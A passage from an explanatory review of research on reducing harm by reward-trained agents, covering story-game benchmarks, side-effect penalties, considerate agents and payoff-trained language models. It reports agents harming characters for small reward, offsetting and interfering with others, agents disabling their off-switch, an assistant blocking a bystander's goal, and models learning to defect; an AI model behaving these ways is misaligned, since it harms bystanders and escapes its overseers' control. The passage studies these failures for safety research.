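| Trained on reward only | 29.7 | 176.6 | 162.2 | 141.8 |
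| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106.3 | 102.3 | 98.4 |

Here, unlike in Jiminy Cricket, training on reward was associated with much more harm. A likely reason is that these agents learned much more about their games. If a game awards points for violence, an agent has to discover those points before they can affect its behaviour, and CALM discovered few of them.

### How much of the harm the score required

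With the artificial conscience, the agents' score fell from 29.7 to 27.7 points, a loss of 7 percent. Their harm to others' well-being fell from 176.6 to 106.3, which removed 92 percent of the harm beyond what random play causes. Most of that extra harm was therefore not needed for the score.

As in the field game, the agents probably harmed characters for even tiny gains, which can add up to a lot of harm and very little score. The difference of 2 points may be roughly what all the extra harm added to the score, although some of it could also come from classifier errors or chance differences between training runs.

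Some harm appears to be necessary. Mujtaba and colleagues report that some scenes require an ethical violation to continue or to unlock an achievement, and that in others every option involves one. They also tested an agent that ignored points and used the true labels to avoid one kind of harm at a time. It still killed 30 percent as often as random play. A lower rate may be possible, because choosing scene by scene can lead to a situation where killing is the only way out.

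Mujtaba and colleagues' own method looks much less favourable to the idea that harm is unnecessary. It leaves the trained agent as it is and adjusts its choices only when it plays. They convert the agent's action values into probabilities, P_agent, and use a classifier to produce a second set, P_filter, in which actions that seem less harmful are more likely. The agent then acts according to a mixture:

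π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_filter(a)

At α = 0 the trained agent decides everything, and at α = 1 the filter does. Each filter targets one kind of harm, and the killing and well-being columns below each show results for the matching filter. The points are averages over all the filters.

| α | Points | Harm to others' well-being | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 176.6 | 162.2 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 117.9 | 104.0 |
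| 0.5 | 15.6 | 102.5 | 101.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 96.4 | 50.4 |

The agent loses a third of its points at α = 0.2 and nearly half at α = 0.5. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that reward and ethical behaviour necessarily trade off. But judging by their formula, the loss could instead occur because the mixture interferes with harmless choices too.

Suppose a scene offers two harmless options, only one of which leads towards a prize. The filter gives each a probability of one half because both are harmless. An agent that would otherwise always choose correctly does so 90 percent of the time at α = 0.2 and 75 percent at α = 0.5. If the prize takes ten such choices in a row, the chance of reaching it falls to 35 percent at α = 0.2 and 6 percent at α = 0.5. By contrast, the artificial conscience affects harmless options only when its classifiers wrongly flag them as harmful.

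An experiment that Mujtaba and colleagues ran for a different purpose supports this explanation. To check that their method could steer agents in any direction, they reversed the filters to favour harm. At α = 0.2, the agent trained on reward then scored 19.3 points, practically the same as the 19.2 it scored when the filters discouraged harm. If avoiding harm had caused the loss of points, the loss should have disappeared when the filters favoured harm.

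The reversed filter, which encourages harm, also lowered it. At α = 0.2, harm to others' well-being fell from the original 176.6 to 112.3 when the filter encouraged it and 117.9 when the filter discouraged it. Most of that fall must come from disrupting a policy that had learned to do harm, since it happened with both filters. The filter's direction matters more at higher values of α. At α = 0.8, killing was 74.1 when the filter discouraged it and 144.4 when the filter encouraged it. A useful further test would be to mix in a filter with no preference and see how many points the agent loses.

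The timing of the restriction also matters. An agent trained with an artificial conscience can find another way to earn points when the harmful one is blocked. If the restriction applies only during play, the agent keeps trying the route it learned in training and has no alternative when the filter blocks it.

The two results therefore don't have equal weight. An agent that earns nearly as many points with much less harm proves that the extra harm was unnecessary, but when an agent loses points under a filter, that proves only that this filter lowers the score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a result between these two, in which an oversight method removed most violations in one MACHIAVELLI game and kept about three-quarters of the reward.

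### How reliable the comparison is

The figures in the MACHIAVELLI tables are averages over ten games that differ widely. For agents trained on reward alone, harm to others' well-being averages 177 with a standard deviation of 152, and killing averages 162 with a standard deviation of 190. With only ten games, the standard errors of these averages are about 48 and 60, so a few violent games may well produce most of the excess over random play. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the variation to points being tied to unethical acts more in some games than in others.

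The difference between the filtered and unfiltered agents was statistically significant for most kinds of harm, but not for stealing, spying or trespassing. The paper reports no spread for the agents with the artificial conscience, so the most important comparison, 176.6 against 106.3, is also one of the least certain. The evidence from Jiminy Cricket makes the result more believable, since a different agent in different games also lost little progress when it stopped doing most of its harm.

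The results also depend on which games were chosen. Mujtaba and colleagues picked the ten in which the various kinds of harm were best represented, and left out any game that lacked one of them. That makes sense for testing a filter, but it means the results describe games with a lot of wrongdoing. Each game's writer decided how much harm a score requires, and a writer who wants an exciting plot has reasons to reward a fight that the designer of a delivery robot would not have.

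### More play, more harm

An agent that survives longer and sees more scenes has more opportunities to hurt people. This could explain part of the gap between the random agent and the agent trained on reward, because both benchmarks add up harm over a playthrough. It is a much weaker explanation for the gap between the agents with and without an artificial conscience, because those agents earned similar numbers of points and so probably got about equally far.

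More recent data from the Infocom games show how large this effect can be. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, had language models play the same 25 games with similar harm labels. The models received an instruction to finish the game but no training on its points. Progress here is the share of essential puzzles and story milestones the model reached. Most runs lasted up to 500 steps, and Phan and colleagues extended some to 800:

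| Model, without hints | Progress at 500 steps | Harm at 500 steps | Progress at 800 steps | Harm at 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 41.2% | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 35.7% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 16.0 | 27.4% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 25.4% | 39.8 |

The extra 300 steps added at most 5 percentage points of progress for these models, but harm rose by more than a third for o3 and more than doubled for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Harm evidently depends more on time spent playing than on how far the story advances, and a stuck player may start trying things that hurt people. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when playthroughs differ in length.

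By that measure, GPT-5 did about 3.4 points of harm per 100 steps in the shorter runs. CALM, starting from the beginning of the games, did 3.5 per playthrough of at most 100 commands. The rates are strikingly similar given that GPT-5 is a far more capable player, though the two experiments don't measure harm and progress in exactly the same way.

Models that get further in a game don't always do more harm. When Phan and colleagues gave the models the official hint booklets, o3's progress nearly doubled, from 30.9 to 60.4 percent, while its harm fell from 18.7 to 17.2. GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8 to 70.0 percent, and its harm rose from 17.2 to 21.8. Without hints, Grok 4 got about as far as o3 but did over 60 percent more harm. Each figure comes from a single run of each game, so small differences mean little.

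The language-model results in Mujtaba and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret. The model hardly managed to play the games, so its moderate harm scores are poor evidence that it was avoiding harm. They chose Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so that others could repeat the work. It scored 12.8 points, barely above random play, and 80.8 on killing. With an added instruction to be a good and moral person, its killing score fell to 77.2, but its score for harm to others' well-being rose from 97.9 to 100.6.

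Newer models have replaced every model named here, and developers' models are now routinely compared on harm in story games. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index from late 2025 that includes both MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6 on a scale where 0 is safest. But the index averages these two tests with four others, which cover areas such as virology questions and overconfidence, so a model's rank is weak evidence of how it treats fictional characters. The scores also don't isolate the effect of training on points. How a language model behaves when told to win is a separate question from what reward teaches an agent that starts with no idea of how to behave.

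### What the labels count

The numbers so far depend on a judgment of what is harmful and how much it matters. To check how consistently people make that judgment, Hendrycks and colleagues had two people label the same 42 scenes from three games. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95 percent of the time. Both worked from the same list of examples, so their agreement shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that its weights are right.

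The weights can change which method looks best. Under the standard scheme, one killing counts as much as three acts of trespassing. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second classifier, trained to judge how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is. Overall, it did worse than the one trained on moral judgments, with a harm score of 2.44 against 1.90, but it did better on acts of degree 3 alone, with 0.040 against 0.054. The researchers mention that someone might want murder to weigh 100 times as much as theft. If theft stays at 2 and every act of degree 3 rises to 200, the order reverses, with totals of about 5.1 for the pleasantness classifier and 5.4 for the moral one.

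In those figures, acts of degree 3 accounted for less than 3 percent of the total harm done by agents with the moral classifier. Almost all of the harm was theft, rudeness, trespassing and similar acts.

Reducing one kind of harm may increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in these games. Most people would call that an improvement, but a count that gives each violation the same weight would show no change. Killing and physical harm, however, rose and fell together, so a filter aimed at either reduced both.

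The classifiers also make errors. Killings are rare among the thousands of actions in these games, so even a fairly accurate classifier raises many false alarms. The classifier for killing caught 94 percent of real cases, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because missing a real violation seems worse than being too careful. Still, each false alarm pushes the agent away from an action that may have been harmless and useful, which can also lower its score without preventing any harm.

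A filter of this kind also protects characters only from the acts its makers chose to label, and it can be used to increase harm as well as reduce it. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the killing filter and applied it at α = 0.8 to agents trained with an artificial conscience, the agents' killing score rose from 102.3 to 163.0, about the level of agents trained without one.

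## Penalising harm without listing every harm

A side-effect penalty doesn't need labels like those in the story games. It lowers the agent's reward for changing its surroundings, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

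Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure d gives the difference between the two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty that stops an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, but not from breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the penalty is β times the deviation, each breakage counts as a deviation of 0.2, the route through the vase saves 2 points, and the omelette is worth 50. The agent spares the vase if β is above 10 and still makes the omelette if β is below 250. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much it was worth.

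The same arithmetic limits the protection. If injuring a bystander also counted as 0.2 and earned 50 points, an agent with β below 250 would do it. Large gains have to be able to outweigh the penalty, or the agent couldn't do its job. The penalty therefore works much better against incidental harm, which the agent can usually avoid with little loss of reward, than against instrumental harm that earns a large reward.

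### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from acting. Krakovna and colleagues show this on a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt, so only the penalty gives it a reason to push the dish.

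Suppose an eaten dish counts as a deviation of 0.3 from the starting state, a dish pushed off the belt counts as 0.1, and the penalty weight β is 30. The agent scores 50 − 9 = 41 points if it lets the diner eat and 50 − 3 = 47 if it pushes the dish off the belt. These numbers are invented, but the agents in the experiment did push the dish off when the baseline was the starting state, with either of two widely used deviation measures. Agents with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. Krakovna and colleagues call the penalised agents' behaviour interference.

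The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that case the diner would have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in a second game, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 point on each of the last 15 steps, leaving the vase off the belt earns 35 points, while putting it back after collecting the reward earns nearly 50. With several deviation measures, the agents did put it back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

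*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent incurs one penalty, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting.

But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one with the action and one without it, and compare them.

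Even with that remedy, doing nothing can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering, so it would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley add that such an agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

In another example, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The simulation penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the agent is compared with doing nothing, which would now leave the vase broken, so it gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with what would have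 happened if it had done nothing from the start.

The same baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both cancel the effect of an earlier action, and a comparison with inaction gives the agent a reason to do either. Which of them is good depends on what people wanted, which the baseline doesn't include. The test games in the 2020 paper don't include the vase on the belt.

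### Measuring the deviation

Counting everything that has changed would treat a box moved across a room like a box stuck in a corner. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure what the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.

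Penalising an agent for losing the ability to restore the starting position fails in the box game from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where pushing the box right leaves it movable and pushing it down traps it in a corner. The agent cannot restore the starting position exactly after either push, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route, which traps the box. Under the same measure, breaking a hundred vases receives no larger a penalty than breaking one.

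Relative reachability averages the loss over all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are ten states, γ is 1, and the agent could reach all ten from the baseline. If pushing the box to the right puts two states out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts six out of reach, the deviations are 0.2 and 0.6. The agent then takes the safe route if 0.4β exceeds the value of the extra steps. In the experiment, agents with this measure performed almost perfectly for every baseline.

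Turner and colleagues use a broader measure, called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Suppose the agent could expect rewards of 6 and 4 under two auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and 3 and 4 if it breaks a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then λ × 3/10, or about 0.2 at Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67.

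The auxiliary goals were generated at random, so they contained no information about what the designer wanted. As few as five were enough to avoid side effects. The proposed explanation is that damage tends to affect many goals at once. For example, a broken machine is useless for every product it could have made.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects people to switch it off can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Krakovna and colleagues' test with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not. However, penalising gains also penalises useful improvements.

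An agent using a version of the method that didn't simulate the future still disabled the switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250 under that goal. Waiting one more step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The unscaled penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with actually being switched off would have made it 250.

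### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the reason side effects matter to the designer, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It adds a reward for keeping other tasks possible:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to complete it. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If γ is 0.99, a task three steps away is worth about 0.97, or 0 if it requires a vase that the agent has broken.

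On its own, this reward makes the agent take the sushi, because a dish someone has eaten can't be used in any future task. The full method also simulates a second agent that has done nothing so far, and rewards a task only once both agents have completed it. If the environment is not random, the value of a task becomes the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore gets no credit for saving food that the diner would have eaten.

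The paper also defines interference exactly. An auxiliary reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, some policy would earn more of that reward than following the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in environments without randomness. This table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per game:

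| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the last two games, the agent collects coins while boxes stand in its way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the game's starting state loses that reward when it collects one. With no more of that reward to lose, it pushes the boxes against the walls. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory in the game with three boxes. A version that estimates task values with a neural network could handle that game, but about a third of the side effects remained.

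### SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test because its levels have billions of possible states and its patterns change on their own. Wainwright and Eckersley rewarded agents for building patterns in marked squares or for clearing red cells, then tested them on 100 levels per task. Green patterns didn't affect the reward.

The damage done by agents trained on reward alone fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as they stopped wandering about and concentrated on the task. It then levelled off while their performance kept improving, because they still took the easiest route when it caused harm.

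Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, leaving out the agent and its goals. Some levels also contained spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. Damage is on a scale where 1 is the most an agent could do:

| Task | Penalty weight | Task performed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
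| Building | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
| Building | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Clearing | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| Clearing | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| Clearing | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Building, with spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.27 |
| Building, with spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.23 |
| Building, with spawners | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Clearing, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| Clearing, with spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.10 |
| Clearing, with spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |

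Without spawners, a weight of 1 cut damage by 40 percent in building and 30 percent in clearing, and reduced performance modestly. With spawners, damage was low at a weight of 1.5 because the agents had almost stopped doing the task.

The penalty also caused interference like that in the sushi game. When agents had to clear cells near spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Untouched patterns score about 0.09. The agents destroyed new cells because each one was a change from the starting state. In a separate task where agents only had to reach an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the share that reached it from 64 to 7 percent without reducing the damage.

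Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Random goals would have been too hard to learn in so large a world. They let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The results, relative to an agent trained on reward alone, were:

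| Task | Damage | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Clearing, easier levels | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues suggest that the agents gained reward because the penalty helped them learn faster. A penalty can only lower the best achievable score, but these agents were playing far below that level.

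The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the easier building levels, the same settings left just over half the damage instead of 28 percent. In the main comparison, agents trained and were tested on the same eight levels, and damage tended to rise when the researchers used more levels. Agents trained with the simple penalty on changed cells did less damage than those trained with the new method in two of the three tasks without spawners, but they earned less reward. With spawners, they usually earned no reward.

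### Setting the weight

If the penalty weight λ is too large, the agent stops acting or never finishes its task. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' agent became more cautious as λ rose and eventually stood still. In the small grids, reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore incurs a penalty of λ and gives a total reward of 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

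Choosing a good weight, β, for the penalty can require knowing which effects are harmful, and the penalty is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best score on the hidden performance function, which already counted the harm. Their 2020 paper gives a more realistic rule, which is to use the largest β that still lets the agent complete its task.

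*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, whose method was among those in the story-game results, extends attainable utility preservation in two ways. It replaces the Q-values with scores of any kind, so the method can be used outside gridworlds, and it adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs. The adjustment comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it requires feedback about which outcomes were undesirable, so it covers only harms that someone or something can detect.

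### Counting what others can expect

All the measures so far concern what the agent itself could still do. They protect another person only if harming them also changes the agent's own options. In Gathering, a rival that is shot returns after a fixed time, so relative reachability with γ = 1 would give little or no penalty for the shot, even though the rival missed out on apples while it was gone.

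Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the agent's reward depend on what others can expect after it has finished. Until the last step of its task, the agent receives α₁r₁, its own reward multiplied by a weight. On the last step it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V gives the total future reward someone could expect from the final state s′, and P(V) is the probability that V is correct. The agent is selfish if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own reward if α₁ = 0. One variant uses the lowest V instead of the average, to protect whoever would be worst off. Another gives no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start, so the agent has a reason to avoid harm but not to help.

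In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that opens with a single shared key. Each step costs 1 point, and both agents act at the same time, so the first agent's reward includes α₂ times the second agent's reward throughout. The second agent follows a fixed routine. With α₁ = 1, the results are:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent |
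|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so α₂ has to exceed 1 for that to be worthwhile.

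With α₁ = 1, the agent avoids a harm if α₂ times the victim's loss is greater than its own gain. Unlike a penalty on lost options, this penalty grows with the victim's loss, so it can also stop instrumental harm. But with α₂ = 1, the agent will still take 50 points for itself when doing so makes someone else lose 20. Preventing that requires α₂ to be above 2.5. The experiment with the key is an easy test, because the selfish agent gains almost nothing from the harm.

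A high weight on one person can also leave another worse off. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. The garden's owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route.

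The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, but it does need probabilities for what they value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain these. If one person's rewards are on a much larger scale than another's, equal weights would not mean equal concern. Because the main version counts others' losses only at the end of the task, an agent may also be able to avoid the penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count in full and finishing is always possible.

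### Taking the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimate what others want by assuming that they want what the agent wants. The agent learns its own Q-values in the usual way, then imagines that it and the other have swapped places. It chooses actions using a second set of values, which it trains towards

β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s′_swapped, a′)

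Here β measures how selfish the agent is, not the penalty weight. At β = 1 the agent considers only itself, and at β = 0 it considers only its estimate of the other's prospects.

In the first of two experiments, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat disappears, and the game ends if the robot is harmed. Since the cat is the only danger in the room, harming it can be instrumental to the robot's survival.

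Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, though they eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. This was a harder test than the game with the shared key, because the robot had much to gain from causing harm.

The second experiment has nine batteries that both the robot and a human can collect. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. If the robot has four and the human has one, the next battery is worth 0.6 to the robot and 0.9 to the human. Their rewards were most equal when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. Selfish robots hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

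The robot doesn't need to know what the cat wants, but it does need to locate the cat, even when the cat is outside its field of view. Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand. Projecting its own rewards onto others can also mislead the robot. For example, it may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but doing the same to a cat would hurt the cat. A robot that can't be hurt would have no experience from which to learn that injuries are bad for others.

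### Sharing out the blame

Several agents can do harm together that none would do alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that block a corridor to human workers when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central program calculates a joint penalty R_N and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it:

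bᵢ = ½ [R_max + R_N − min R_N(i)]

Bᵢ = R_N × bᵢ / Σb

R_max is the largest possible penalty, and min R_N(i) is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. The formula also has a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

Suppose the penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. Robot A could have reduced it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and robot B could not have reduced it. Then b is 7 for A and 5 for B, so A's share is 3.5 and B's is 2.5. B gets over 40 percent of the penalty even though it could not have reduced it.

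In a trial, two physical robots encountered harmful states at an average rate of 40 percent when they considered only their tasks and 10 percent with this method. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested a version of the considerate agent's reward that they had changed to fit their problem. Its rate was 47 percent, worse than with no correction, but because of the changes this is weak evidence against the original.

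Their robots put the task first and reduce side effects only as far as the task allows, so the method can't prevent harm, however severe, that the best way of doing the task requires. It also needs a model of the joint penalty, which the designer supplies or the system learns from human feedback. Someone has to recognise the blocked corridor as a harm before the method can divide the blame for it.

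### Helping one person at another's expense

Even an agent built to help can harm people its objective leaves out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that helps one user in a gridworld that also contains a bystander. The paper tests different objectives for the assistant, including the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much control the user has over future states. How often a highly capable assistant disempowered the bystander depended strongly on its objective.

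The effect of letting the assistant freeze the bystander also depended on the objective. Freezing is instrumental harm if the bystander's movements get in the way of helping the user. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has no such incentive to freeze the bystander, because it calculates empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random.

Such an assistant can still do incidental harm. In some games where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. The bystander kept trying to reach the goal and failed. The assistant had no information that the square was anyone's goal, and moved only if the user headed towards it.

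A stepwise penalty would not penalise the assistant for standing there, because the penalty's baseline is standing still. Relative reachability wouldn't help much either, since the assistant can step aside at any time and so loses few options of its own. A considerate agent would have a reason to move only if the value functions it received included one for someone who wanted to reach that square.

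## Language models trained to win a contest

A language model has far more information about what people want than the assistant that stood on the bystander's goal. It learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, including laws, complaints, apologies and advice on how to treat people. Developers then usually train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. If they later reward it only for winning, that training starts with a model that already avoids many harms, whereas the agents in Gathering started with no habits.

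However, a model can know what harm is and still be trained on a reward that doesn't count it. Its earlier restraint could then weaken, as Cross and colleagues' optimiser illustrates. The optimiser favours high-value actions more strongly as its strength k rises. Suppose a model makes a false claim in 1 percent of its sales pitches, and a pitch with a false claim earns 1 point more than an honest one. At k = 1 the share of false pitches rises to 2.7 percent, and at k = 5 it reaches 60 percent. If false claims earn nothing extra, the share stays at 1 percent however large k is.

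On this simple account, training that rewards only outcomes weakens a model's restraint only where harm increases its reward. In practice, training on one task can also affect the model's conduct in another, because all its answers depend on the same network.

Language models' restraint is also incomplete before this training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language models with no special training on games often failed to act morally in social dilemmas when doing so lowered their payoff. The fair comparison for a trained model is therefore the same model before training, not perfect behaviour.

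### Rewarding a model with game payoffs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, made that comparison with Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat. They compared several rewards:

- The payoff reward is the number of points the model wins for itself.
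- The deontological reward, named after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, subtracts a penalty ξ if the model defects against a player who cooperated on the previous move. It ignores points.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.
- A combined reward adds the deontological penalty to the model's own points.

With the payoff reward, the model learned to defect nearly 100 percent of the time. Training with the moral rewards led to more cooperative play and could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

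The payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) show how the rewards differ. The two players' total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so under the utilitarian reward cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This reward is equivalent to sharing all rewards equally and has the same weakness, because the model will keep cooperating with a player who exploits it. Under the combined reward, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 minus the penalty ξ and cooperating is worth 3, so in a single round the penalty must exceed 2 to change the model's choice.

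The penalty also has a gap. A model that always defects would incur it only once against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move. From then on the opponent defects too, and the rule does not penalize defecting against a defector.

A payoff reward can favour cooperation against some opponents. Against an opponent that copies the player's previous move, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperation is better if the discount factor is above 1/2. A model that defects almost every time may therefore have learned which move earns the most points in the current round, but little about how that move affects later rounds.

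All the models were prompted to get the highest score, whichever reward they were trained on, which complicates the result a little. This shared instruction can't explain why the trained models differed from one another, but it may have made defection easier to learn than it would have been from the reward alone.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. The order of the labels for the two moves makes this result harder to interpret, because a model that has only learned to prefer the label in a certain position will seem to act morally in any game where that label stands for cooperation.

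*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to show that the model learned a general moral rule. It says that work that fine-tunes models on examples of good choices instead of rewards is also limited to particular games. In one example of such work, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would each choose in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then trains GPT-4o to copy those choices.

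The objection seems right. Defecting in a matrix of points is also a poor measure of harmlessness, because a model may treat the matrix as an exam question with a known answer. The experiment is still useful because it shows that, in this small model, earlier training did not prevent a payoff reward from producing almost complete defection.

### Reasoning models in public-goods games

Two studies from 2025 seem to show the same effect in much larger models. Both compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. If training that rewards only outcomes made models selfish, reasoning models should cooperate less.

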